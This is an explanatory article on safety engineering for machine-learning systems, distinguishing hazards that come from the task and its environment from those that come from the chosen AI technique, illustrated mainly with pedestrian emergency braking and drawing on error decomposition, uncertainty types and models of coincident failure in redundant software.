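# Task-inherent and technique-specific safety challenges in machine-learning systems

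## What the distinction says and where it comes from

A task-inherent challenge is a safety problem that comes from the difficulty of the task and its environment, so any method given the same task and sensors would face it. A technique-specific challenge comes from properties of the AI method the developers chose, and it could change if they chose another. Most writing on the distinction concerns road vehicles, where a learned component may decide whether a car brakes, but the distinction applies wherever a trained model does work that can hurt people.

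An automatic emergency braking system can show both kinds of problem. Software searches images from a forward-facing camera for obstacles, works out whether the car is about to hit one, and if so applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb just as glare from a low sun wipes out the part of the image where the pedestrian stands. This problem is task-inherent because no method can read from an image what the image does not contain. A neural network would miss the pedestrian, and so would hand-written rules or a person looking at the same image. A radar might find the pedestrian, but adding one changes the equipment rather than the method of reading images.

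Now suppose the sky is overcast and the pedestrian is in plain view. The network detects the pedestrian in one image but classifies the next as an empty road, though the two differ only by changes to a few pixels that are too faint for a person to notice. The second image still contains all the information the task requires, so the fault is in the network, and another method might not have it. In either case the car may fail to brake, and a bystander could not tell which kind of failure had occurred.

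### Hazards, requirements and assurance

In safety engineering, harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting, so a safe system still carries some risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, to keep the risk from a hazard tolerable.

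A small research system called SMIRK shows how these pieces fit together. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it as an open demonstrator of emergency braking for pedestrians, and it runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) identifies two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team addressed both hazards with one safety requirement, that the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They then derived requirements for the learned component alone. For example, it must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar puts the time to collision under four seconds, and it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians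 within 50 metres.

All these requirements hold only within the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Borg and colleagues deliberately limited SMIRK's domain to a country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. A low sun is outside this domain, so their safety claim does not cover glare.

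Assurance concerns whether there is good reason to believe that a system meets a requirement, which is separate from whether it does. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses an international standard's definition of assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim is or will be satisfied. Engineers set out those grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence and stated assumptions. When the claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, this is often called a safety case. SMIRK's safety case rests on 34 documents and data sets, including the requirements, images and test results, even though it covers only a single component on an almost empty road.

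### How a model learns from examples

To build such a detector with supervised learning, developers collect images and label each one with the right answer, such as "pedestrian", instead of writing a description of what a pedestrian looks like. A training algorithm runs the network on the images, measures its errors with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss. A large network has millions or billions of these numbers. The National Academies point out that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even a network that makes no errors on the training images is not guaranteed to be correct on new ones.

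Borg and colleagues generated SMIRK's images in the simulator. Eight human figures each crossed the road or walked along it in 616 scenarios, at varying speeds, angles and distances. The team used three figures for development and held back the other five for testing. The only child appeared in the final verification data, so the detector had to recognise a child after training only on adults.

The examples thus serve much of the purpose that a written specification serves for ordinary software. If they leave out a case, the developers have not specified what the system should do in it, and the omission can be hard to see. Engineers can look for a missing case in conventional code by reading it line by line, but they cannot read a billion numbers that way.

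### The two categories

The rest of this subject builds on the distinction as Rueß and Burton (2022) give it in *Safe AI*. Harald Rueß works at fortiss, a Bavarian research institute for software-intensive systems, and Simon Burton was then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. They argue that anyone who wants an adequate set of assurance methods must first be clear about which problem the methods address, and they divide the problems roughly into those inherent to the task and those specific to the technique.

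Their first category covers challenges that come from the inherent difficulty of the task. These are the complexity and unpredictability of the environment and the resulting semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. Rueß and Burton call these factors "independent of the actual AI or ML techniques used" and assign them to systems safety engineering, which considers the whole system in its surroundings. This work includes deciding what level of risk is socially and legally tolerable and designing a system that can withstand conditions its designers did not foresee.

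The second category covers challenges that come from using a specific technique. Methods differ in how well people can explain and predict their results, and Rueß and Burton contrast linear regression, which fits a simple weighted sum to the data, with deep neural networks. The two may also differ greatly in accuracy on a given task, so switching to the more transparent method can reduce performance. The assurance work is narrower than in the first category because system designers have already allocated a performance requirement to the learned component. The remaining task is to show that the component meets it, with a level of confidence that matches the risk.

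Rueß and Burton describe the categories as "closely inter-related" because, if a network is sensitive to small changes in its input, the engineers of the whole system must decide how much of that uncertainty the other components can absorb. SMIRK, for example, requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image, so a single flicker of the kind described above need not become a hazard. The categories are also related earlier, when engineers choose to use machine learning. They often do so because sensor data are noisy and incomplete, and the learned component then adds uncertainty of its own.

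Rueß and Burton present their paper as a thought outline and say that many of its claims still need to be substantiated or disproved. They offer the two categories as a way to organise the work, and they report no measurement of how much risk falls into each.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) contained a similar separation three years earlier. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, writing from the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, traced the problems of such systems to two origins, the learned models and the open environments in which vehicles drive. They called the problem of open environments "not directly related to machine learning", but treated it alongside the others because engineers use learned models to capture those environments.

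On the side of the models they listed four things that are lacking:

- **Requirements specification.** Developers usually split one pool of data into training and test images, so nobody has stated in advance which conditions the model must handle.
- **Design specification.** Training sets the model's internal numbers, and engineers cannot choose them by hand.
- **Interpretability.** Engineers can observe the activity inside a network without understanding it.
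- **Robustness.** A slight change in the input can change the result drastically.

Kuwajima and colleagues checked 366 elementary measures in a conventional software quality standard against each of the four items to see how much this disturbs established practice. They judged that 20 of the 1,464 combinations caused trouble, mostly because of missing requirements and missing robustness. The count depends on their judgement and weights every measure equally, so it does not show that the trouble is small.

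They also draw the boundary slightly differently from Rueß and Burton. One reason they give for the lack of requirements is that "pedestrian" is hard to define for an emergency brake, since people may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas. They count this difficulty as a characteristic of learned models. Yet a programmer writing rules by hand would need the same definition, so by Rueß and Burton's test the difficulty belongs to the task.

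### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Part of the interest in the distinction comes from a mismatch with older safety standards. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), addresses hazards that arise from "malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a chip that wears out, and systematic failures, such as a software bug. Both result from faults, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes as abnormal conditions that can cause a part or a system to fail. Engineers ask how each part can fail, trace the effects through the system to the vehicle's behaviour, and add safeguards where the result would be dangerous.

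The method suits a brake controller whose correct behaviour is known. It does not assess whether that behaviour is good enough. The first edition of the standard (ISO, 2011) explicitly excluded nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when everything works.

A learned detector can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. The camera delivers a proper image, the processor computes every step correctly, and the code contains no bug, but the output is "no pedestrian" when one is present. ISO has since added a companion standard for hazards that come from insufficient specification or performance, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and a further document specific to AI, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

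However, a hazard that arises without a fault can belong to either category. Glare can cause a system to miss a pedestrian without any fault, even if the system has no learned component. The same caution applies to Rueß and Burton's wider case against applying the old standards to AI. They write that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes testing meaningful, and well-defined operating conditions. An emergency braking system built from hand-written rules would also act too fast for a driver to correct it and would operate on the same open road, so only the assumption of deterministic behaviour has much to do with the choice of an AI technique.

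### Why the source matters in practice

Developers can spend their whole budget on the wrong source of a hazard without removing the hazard. Nolte and colleagues work through a hypothetical example step by step. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. The hazardous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed too high for the car to stop in time. They trace the cause to the specification, which omitted hidden areas that may contain people. At that point in the analysis, the cause does not depend on how anyone implements the system.

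To fix this, developers add hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to people who may be in them. If a team instead blamed the network and trained it on ten times as many pictures of visible pedestrians, the detector would improve but the collision would still happen. If the car uses learned components, their training data must also include labelled hidden areas.

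The opposite mistake is to simplify the task when the weakness lies in the technique. SMIRK's designers simplified the task about as far as they could, but still judged that the detector needed a second learned model to reject images unlike the training data, so that the car would not brake for a cone or a box. Narrowing the operational design domain had removed glare, but it could not make the network's output reliable on unfamiliar input.

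*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the same error in the choice of methods. AI developers have borrowed established techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences, and red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. According to the paper, most proposals adopt these techniques without regard to the type of risk each was designed to address.

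Nolte and colleagues want engineers to distinguish AI-specific risks from those of the open world, but they object that current research and standards divide challenges too strictly into "AI-related" and "non-AI-related", when much of the analysis could serve both. In the wider debate, some authors hold that the task and its open environment are the main source of difficulty, while others stress problems that the technique introduces and that need their own assurance methods. A third group accepts both sources but denies that they can be assured separately. A more sceptical position is that thorough testing of the finished system makes the distinction unnecessary.

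## How an error can be divided between task and technique

Judging whether the task or the technique causes more danger requires a way to divide a system's errors between the two. The National Academies offer a first division for machine vision, based on two causes of error. The visual signal can be ambiguous, especially when an object is far away or when the camera must work in darkness, rain, fog or smoke. The learned model is also imperfect, even when the signal is good. They trace this imperfection to gaps in the training data, wrong labels, a tendency to do worse on uncommon cases, and reliance on accidental patterns. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

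These causes roughly match the two categories of challenge. Fog would hinder any method that used the same camera, whereas the mistake about snow came from learning by example. But this account doesn't quantify how much each cause contributes, and a detector that misses a distant pedestrian in fog may fail for both reasons. Statistical learning theory quantifies the contributions by splitting a model's error rate into parts. A separate theory, which began with research on critical software in the 1980s, compares the inputs on which different systems fail.

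### Four parts of an error rate

The irreducible error of a task is the error that the best possible decision rule would still make with the same inputs and the same definition of a correct answer. Statisticians call it the Bayes error, and *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) formally defines it as the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the error over all classifiers. Suppose that glare washes out 5% of the images in a test set so completely that nothing in them indicates whether a pedestrian is present, and that 40% of these images contain one. Always answering "no pedestrian" for them is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "pedestrian". If all the other images are clear enough to classify correctly, the best possible rule errs on 40% of 5%, which is 2% of all images.

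A trained model usually does worse than the best possible decision rule, and *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) divides the excess error into three terms. Approximation error is the gap between the best possible rule and the best rule in the model class, which is the set of rules that a given type of model can represent. Estimation error comes from finite data, because the rule that best fits the training images is generally not the one that does best on new images. Optimisation error comes from imperfect training, since the algorithm may stop before it finds the rule that best fits the data.

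Suppose that the best network of the chosen design would err on 2.5% of new images, and that the network the developers actually trained errs on 4%. Suppose also that a network fitted perfectly to their training images would err on 3.6%. The split is then:

trained model's error = irreducible + approximation + estimation + optimisation

4.0% = 2.0% + 0.5% + 1.1% + 0.4%

On 10,000 images, the network makes 400 errors, 200 more than the best possible rule. The split applies only to error rates, so nobody can sort the 400 misclassified images into four groups. The network might happen to answer "pedestrian" correctly on some glare images that the best rule gets wrong, while making additional errors on clear images.

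Developers can measure the 4% on a test set but none of the other figures directly. According to *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction*, approximation error is difficult to estimate even under simplifying assumptions about noise, while theory can at least bound estimation error. Reducing one tends to increase the other, because a richer model class usually contains a better rule but makes it harder to find that rule from limited data. The learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, gives developers a rough indication of the split. The National Academies note that if accuracy is still rising at the end of the curve, more data will help.

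Approximation and optimisation error belong to the technique, since both can change when developers choose another model or training algorithm. Estimation error is harder to assign to one side, because Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, connect the number of examples a model needs with the complexity of both the task and the model. An open road has many rare situations, so any method that learns from examples will be short of data there, but some methods need far more data than others. Burton and Herd therefore list data as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside the model and the task with its inputs.

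The 2% figure also depends on treating all errors as equally bad. On the glare images, the rule with the fewest errors misses every pedestrian. If a miss did ten times as much harm as a false alarm, answering "pedestrian" for every glare image would reduce the expected harm, even though the error rate would rise from 2% to 3% of all images. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) argues that the loss functions used in training usually measure an abstract gap between prediction and truth, not the harm a mistake does to people. A claim about irreducible error in a safety argument should therefore state which errors it counts and how heavily it weights them.

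### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers often express a similar division in terms of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or missing information in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that one could in principle obtain. The National Academies consider it important to divide a classifier's error rate this way. They attribute the epistemic part to insufficient data, and the aleatoric part to causes such as noisy measurements, noisy labels and unmeasured aspects of the environment.

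Developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models, known as an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. They can estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigns to images outside its training data. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "pedestrian" and such predictions are correct 60% of the time, the remaining uncertainty may come from the image.

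The usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do not support assigning the first to the task and the second to the technique. *Position* (2025) points out that they leave out approximation error and estimation bias, a systematic tendency of the training procedure to arrive at the wrong answer. Suppose every model in an ensemble has learned that snow means a bear. Their predictions will agree, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be low. If developers then adjust the output probabilities to match the observed errors, the mistakes about snow will look like noise in the images, and a weakness of the technique will be attributed to the task.

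*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty that no amount of data from the place of use can remove, although a single example from elsewhere can. This conflicts with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can remove. If all the bears in a region stand on snow, a million more photographs from that region will not show whether the label depends on the animal or the background, but one photograph of a bear on grass may. The paper therefore distinguishes between epistemic uncertainty that more samples can reduce and the kind that only a different data source can reduce. Without this distinction, developers who see a flat learning curve may mistake the limit of their data source for the limit of the task.

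### Irreducible with which sensors and labels?

The best possible rule depends on the available inputs, so adding a sensor changes the irreducible error. If a radar made the correct answer clear for three quarters of the glare images in the example, the irreducible error would fall from 2% to 0.5%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, conclude that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the inputs, the possible answers, the model class and how likely each situation is, and that changing these can turn one kind into the other.

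Adding a sensor can also increase the error due to the technique. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring more features of each example reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average if the features are useful, but typically increases epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the network would have to learn how radar echoes and images relate, and with the same number of training examples its estimation error might rise from 1.1% to 1.5%. The total error would still fall from 4.0% to 2.9%, but the technique would now account for more than half of it.

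Labelling mistakes can also raise the measured error. Suppose the people who label the test set make a random mistake on 1% of the images. Even the best possible rule would then appear to err on almost 3% of images instead of 2%, although the images are no harder to read. Careful relabelling would remove this extra error. The National Academies advise developers to identify the sources of aleatoric uncertainty and ask whether better sensors or better labelling could reduce them. They add that some uncertainty will remain, because a vehicle's cameras cannot see around a corner or behind another vehicle.

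### Comparison with a person or another method

Developers can put an upper bound on the irreducible error of a realistic task, although nobody can measure it directly. The best possible rule does at least as well as any actual rule, so the irreducible error cannot exceed the error of any person or system that works from the same inputs. If a person errs on 2.8% of the test images and the network on 4%, the task accounts for at most 2.8 percentage points of the network's error, and the way the developers built and trained the network accounts for at least 1.2.

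Comparing a person's performance with a network's is fair only if both get the same input. A driver who can turn their head and watch a scene develop has more information than a network that receives one still image. If the driver does better, that may show only that the car needs other inputs, and nothing about its method of reading images. The correct answers must also come from a source other than the person's judgement, such as a record of who was on the road, or the person will score perfectly by definition.

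The test set must also be large enough. In the example, a difference of 28 errors against 40 on 1,000 images could easily arise by chance, but 280 against 400 on 10,000 images almost never would.

Even if no person or other method beats the network's 4% error rate, the irreducible error may be much lower, because they may all share a weakness. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which language models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. To establish that an error is irreducible, someone has to show that the inputs lack the necessary information, for instance by finding two indistinguishable images with different correct answers. This is possible for glare or for a pedestrian behind a van, but seldom for a complicated scene in full view.

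### Which inputs are hard, and for which method

An error rate measures how often a system fails, but not on which inputs. A theory of those inputs came from work on redundant software, in which separately written programs do the same job in the hope that they will rarely fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed why two such programs that each fail on one input in a thousand will not necessarily fail together on only one in a million, even if the teams that wrote them worked in complete isolation.

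They imagined the development of a program as a random draw from all the programs that developers might write for the job. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input x. An input here means a whole situation, such as a particular person crossing in particular light. For any single input, two separately drawn programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². The probability that both fail on an input drawn at random is the average of this over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

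E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which cannot be negative. Multiplying the rates therefore gives the right answer only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes it more likely that the other program fails too.

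Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the size of the effect with an assumed spread of difficulty in which a single program failed on two inputs in 10,000. Five programs voting on the output were about a hundred times as reliable as a single program. If their failures had been independent, they would have been more than a hundred thousand times as reliable.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to systems built by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B, and the probability of joint failure becomes:

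E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods together do better than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose that θ = 0.001 for 90% of inputs and θ = 0.1 for the other 10%. The average difficulty is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, so if two systems built by this method failed independently, their joint failure probability would be 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.0010, which is more than eight times as high. Now suppose that the second system comes from a method with the same average difficulty, but a different 10% of inputs are hard for it. On each hard group, one system fails with probability 0.1 and the other with probability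 0.001, so the joint failure probability falls to about 0.00002.

| Inputs that the second system finds hard | Probability that both fail | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10% | 0.0010 | 1,001 |
| Half of the same inputs, half others | 0.00051 | 511 |
| A different 10% | 0.00002 | 21 |
| Result if failures were independent | 0.00012 | 119 |

Each system's individual error rate is the same in every row, so these rates cannot distinguish the rows. If method B uses the same sensors as method A and handles the inputs on which method A fails, the difficulty of those inputs is specific to method A. If both methods fail on the same inputs, the task is a plausible cause. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model in this way to neural networks that classify degraded images.

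### Shared failures are not always the task's fault

Irreducible error produces shared failures. Methods that follow the best rule for the glare images will all output "no pedestrian" and miss the same people. But shared failures can also occur when a good answer is available, as an experiment with AI-written software shows.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five AI coding tools running various models, and asked for programs in three languages. Forty-eight programs passed an entry test, and the researchers then ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115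 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the coding tool did not remove the overlap. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

Of the 48 programs, 27 made no errors, so by the upper-bound argument the irreducible error on those million inputs was zero. Most of the shared failures came from one piece of geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The task makes this mistake easy to make, but it is avoidable. Ron and colleagues also list overlapping training data as a possible influence on the results, which would make the shared mistake partly a product of the technique.

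Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that difficulty depends on the process that produces the programs. They give an example with four possible programs and five inputs. The fourth input has a difficulty of 0.7 because three of the programs fail on it and developers have a 0.7 probability of writing one of those three. If the task and inputs stayed the same but a new process always led developers to the remaining program, the difficulty of the fourth input would fall to zero. The difficulty of the fifth input, on which only that program fails, would rise from 0.3 to 1.

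Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could estimate θ for a real project, since this would take many separately developed programs. This is easier for a neural network, because developers can train the same design many times from different random starting points and count how many networks fail on each image. However, if all the networks learn from the same images, θ will include any difficulty caused by gaps in those images. It therefore describes the difficulty for one design and one data set, and only a comparison with a truly different method can show how much of that difficulty the task would also cause for other methods.

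Researchers can also estimate a task's difficulty from other models' results. The *CLASHarness* (2026) benchmark, which tests AI agents that use computers, applies several checks to each task. Failures clustered for 12 of 15 models, which tended either to pass every check on a task or to fail at least four. Because some tasks may be harder for every model, the analysis grouped tasks by how well the other models had done on them. The clustering remained on easy and intermediate tasks for several leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so shared difficulty does not fully explain it. Like any comparison between related models, this one counts a flaw they all share as task difficulty.

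### Averages and unknown conditions

Both approaches average over inputs, so their results depend on how often each situation occurs. If glare affects 5% of images in summer and 10% in winter, the irreducible error in the example doubles from 2% to 4% without any change to the detector. Burton and Herd point out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations in a setting as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. A split between task and technique is uncertain for the same reason.

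An average can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. If children appear in 1% of the images and the detector misses all of them, this adds only one percentage point to the error rate. Varshney explains that where training examples are absent, a model's answers depend entirely on its inductive bias, the built-in preference for some rules over others. Such a failure may come entirely from the technique even if most of the average error comes from the task. Dividing the error separately for each type of situation makes more sense, and is in line with the National Academies' advice to set and verify accuracy scenario by scenario. However, there are few test images of rare scenarios.

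The difficulty functions average over all the systems that a method might produce. Littlewood and colleagues note that in Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A favourable covariance between two methods therefore does not show that a particular pair of systems, such as two redundant channels in a car, will rarely fail together.

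### When the correct answer is undefined

Neither approach works without an agreed correct answer. Littlewood and colleagues observe that deciding whether an output is a failure typically requires a specification complete enough to judge the output for every possible input. Such specifications are often missing for driving on open roads.

Suppose that 2% of images show a person pushing a bicycle, and half the labellers call the person a pedestrian while half do not. Even the best possible rule will disagree with the labels on half of these images, which adds one percentage point to the irreducible error. The calculation treats this percentage point like the error from glare, but neither radar nor a better network will reduce it. It disappears once the developers decide whether the car must brake for someone pushing a bicycle. Until then, a comparison with human performance does not help,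 because two careful people can give different answers without either making a mistake.

Ron and colleagues encountered a small version of this problem. The specification did not make clear which of two methods the program should use to compute an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results under the specification's rule for comparing nearly equal numbers. Some programs used one method and the reference program used the other, so the differences counted as failures. The same outputs would have counted as correct if the reference program had used the other method.

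## The view that the task is the main source of difficulty

The ambiguity that Ron and colleagues ran into was a single choice between two ways of computing an angle, and one more sentence in the specification would have resolved it. Engineers who see the task as the main source of difficulty argue that driving on an open road involves more such choices than anyone can list. Whether they use a neural network or hand-written rules, engineers building an emergency braking system must decide how it should respond to a person pushing a bicycle, or to a child who may be standing behind a parked van.

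### The semantic gap and its causes

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, base this argument on the semantic gap between what people intend and what they specify. They trace the gap to a complex and unpredictable environment, to the complexity of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

A city street contains road users of many shapes, speeds and abilities, and even a complete description of it would soon be out of date. Burton and colleagues expect new kinds of vehicle to appear in cities and people to change their behaviour around automated cars, so the cars would help to change the environment that their specification describes.

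The car's sensors also give an imperfect view of that environment. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare, which distorts video images, and manhole covers, which can produce false radar echoes. Molloy and McDermid (2022) write in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that colour cameras typically perform poorly in low light and cope worse than human eyes with scenes that contain both very bright and very dark areas. As in the glare example, changing the algorithm would not repair the image.

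Handing decisions from people to machines would cause safety problems even if the sensors were flawless. A person driving from York to London decides the details on the way, but the developers of an automated car must leave those decisions to the machine. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, consider this the most fundamental safety challenge, because the machine lacks a person's understanding of context. They call the use of machine learning "a secondary, but very important, challenge". Their assurance process includes a separate search for decisions that would be undesirable even if the car's internal description of its surroundings were perfect. Suppose that this description correctly places an adult at the kerb, 25 metres ahead and facing the road. Better detection would not settle when the car should brake. If it brakes for everyone at the kerb, it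 will be a nuisance and may be hit from behind, but if it waits until someone steps onto the road, it may brake too late.

The same causes appear in medicine. Burton and colleagues examine AI Clinician, an advisory system for treating sepsis in intensive care. It uses 48 variables from a patient's electronic record to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Doctors disagree about the right balance between the two treatments, so there is no agreed answer to specify. The record also omits some fluid losses and the results of a physical examination. The system might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor could see that the patient already had too much. Any other algorithm that used only the record might make the same mistake.

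The system's own complexity supports this view less well. Some of it comes from the task, since a car in a city needs several kinds of sensor and must combine their readings, but Burton and colleagues also attribute it to the computational techniques inside the system. So although Rueß and Burton assign the semantic gap to the task, one of its causes, the system's complexity, comes partly from the technique.

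Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning does not remove the gap. Developers can supply examples instead of specifying the intended behaviour, but they must then show that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody has written down.

Human drivers pose a problem for the claim that any method would face these difficulties. They have no complete specification either, yet McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that people generally deal well with open environments and partly defined goals. If a person can manage with the same view of the road, then by the comparison in the previous section, at least some of the difficulty lies in the machine. A defender can answer that the claim is more about assurance than performance. Society lets people drive after a short test and judges many of their decisions only afterwards, whereas a manufacturer has to justify its car's decisions before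 selling it. Even if the car drove as well as a careful person, the manufacturer would need an agreed account of good driving.

Comparisons between tasks give the view some support. McDermid and colleagues point to the Docklands Light Railway in London, where driverless trains have long run with a good safety record. Barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) expect a system that reads traffic signs and warns about speed to be easier to assure than one that recognises pedestrians in a city. They attribute the difference to "systematic task complexity", how hard it is to model everything relevant to a function and its operating conditions. It has no accepted measure yet, and they expect any future measure to be relative, ranking tasks against familiar ones. The railway comparison also changes the technique along with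 the task, because a train on a closed track has little need for a learned pedestrian detector.

### What is new with AI and what is not

Nolte and colleagues ask which of these problems are new with AI. The answer depends on what counts as AI, and they object that the European Union's AI Act defines it so broadly that any sufficiently complex set of rules could qualify. They adopt the narrower definition in ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles. That definition covers models that human knowledge does not completely define, including neural networks and older expert systems that draw logical inferences from a store of facts, but excludes programs that only apply predefined rules.

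Nolte and colleagues count several properties of AI models as new. Two of these, the opacity of large networks and their sensitivity to slight changes in the input, are also on Kuwajima and colleagues' list. Nolte and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the same highly nonlinear computation that lets a network approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Training data also raise questions specific to AI, such as whether the labels are right and whether the examples cover the inputs the model will receive.

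Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, make a careful definition of the input space part of the safety argument for a learned model. Nolte and colleagues do not count this requirement as new, because any system on an open road needs such a definition. They take the same position on turning a goal such as "no collisions" into pass-or-fail tests for components, a problem they call "fully independent of how the system is implemented". Manufacturers must also monitor any system on an open road while it is in service, because developers cannot foresee every situation. Unexpected behaviour can emerge from the interaction of many components even if none of them is learned.

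The paper responds in particular to the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who has argued that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", the standard V-shaped development process in which engineers refine requirements step by step and then test the product against each level. Koopman argues that a rigorous process gives engineers a strong initial reason to think a system is safe, which testing then confirms or refutes, and that learning from data removes this reason. Nolte and colleagues agree that the process breaks down, but they attribute much of the problem to the open environment, which would also undermine the requirements for a car without learned components.

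This is a position paper with one hypothetical case, so its division of problems into old and new rests on argument rather than empirical evidence. It also acknowledges that the categories interact. For example, uncertainty about the open world is an old problem, but in a learned system it becomes a question of whether the training data are representative.

### Operating conditions and hazards

On this view, assurance work should start before anyone chooses a method. Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing what the system must do, for whom and where, without reference to any technology. Engineers can then use the results whether a hazard comes from a hardware fault, a weak sensor, an AI model or the specification.

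For an emergency braking system, the first step is to define the operational design domain. Nolte and colleagues use straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction, parked vehicles along the side, and pedestrians. Engineers must state whether the car has to recognise each element and how it should respond. If the detector is a learned model, engineers can use the same list to identify which labels its training data need. Some requirements come from traffic law and public expectations, so engineers need to record which rule or expectation produced each one.

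A definition of the domain also needs evidence that it is the right one. McDermid and colleagues make this the first of eight phases in their process for autonomous systems. Their example is a humanoid robot that could work in a factory or a retirement home. The robot might be physically identical in both places, but its hazards would differ.

The next step is to look for hazards. Molloy and McDermid adapt HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more" or "less" to the flow through a pipe and ask what would happen. For a whole vehicle, they suggest starting with three simple prompts:

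- **Omission.** The system does not perform a function when it should. The car fails to brake for a pedestrian.
- **Commission.** The system performs a function when it should not. The car brakes although the road is clear, and the vehicle behind may hit it.
- **Incorrect.** The system performs the function wrongly. The car brakes too gently to stop in time.

Analysts then trace each hazard back into the system. The controller, which decides when to brake, normally has no way to check the description it receives from perception, so a correct controller can cause a collision if the description omits an obstacle. Molloy and McDermid call a dangerous mismatch between the description and reality a hazardous internal system state. In their analysis, the hazard of braking on a clear road leads to a requirement limiting how often perception may report an obstacle that is not there.

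### How much risk is tolerable

Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Burton and McDermid cite a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one every ten million hours, which they associate with European Union rules on automated driving. Another approach, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. This comparison requires reliable data about the old system in comparable conditions.

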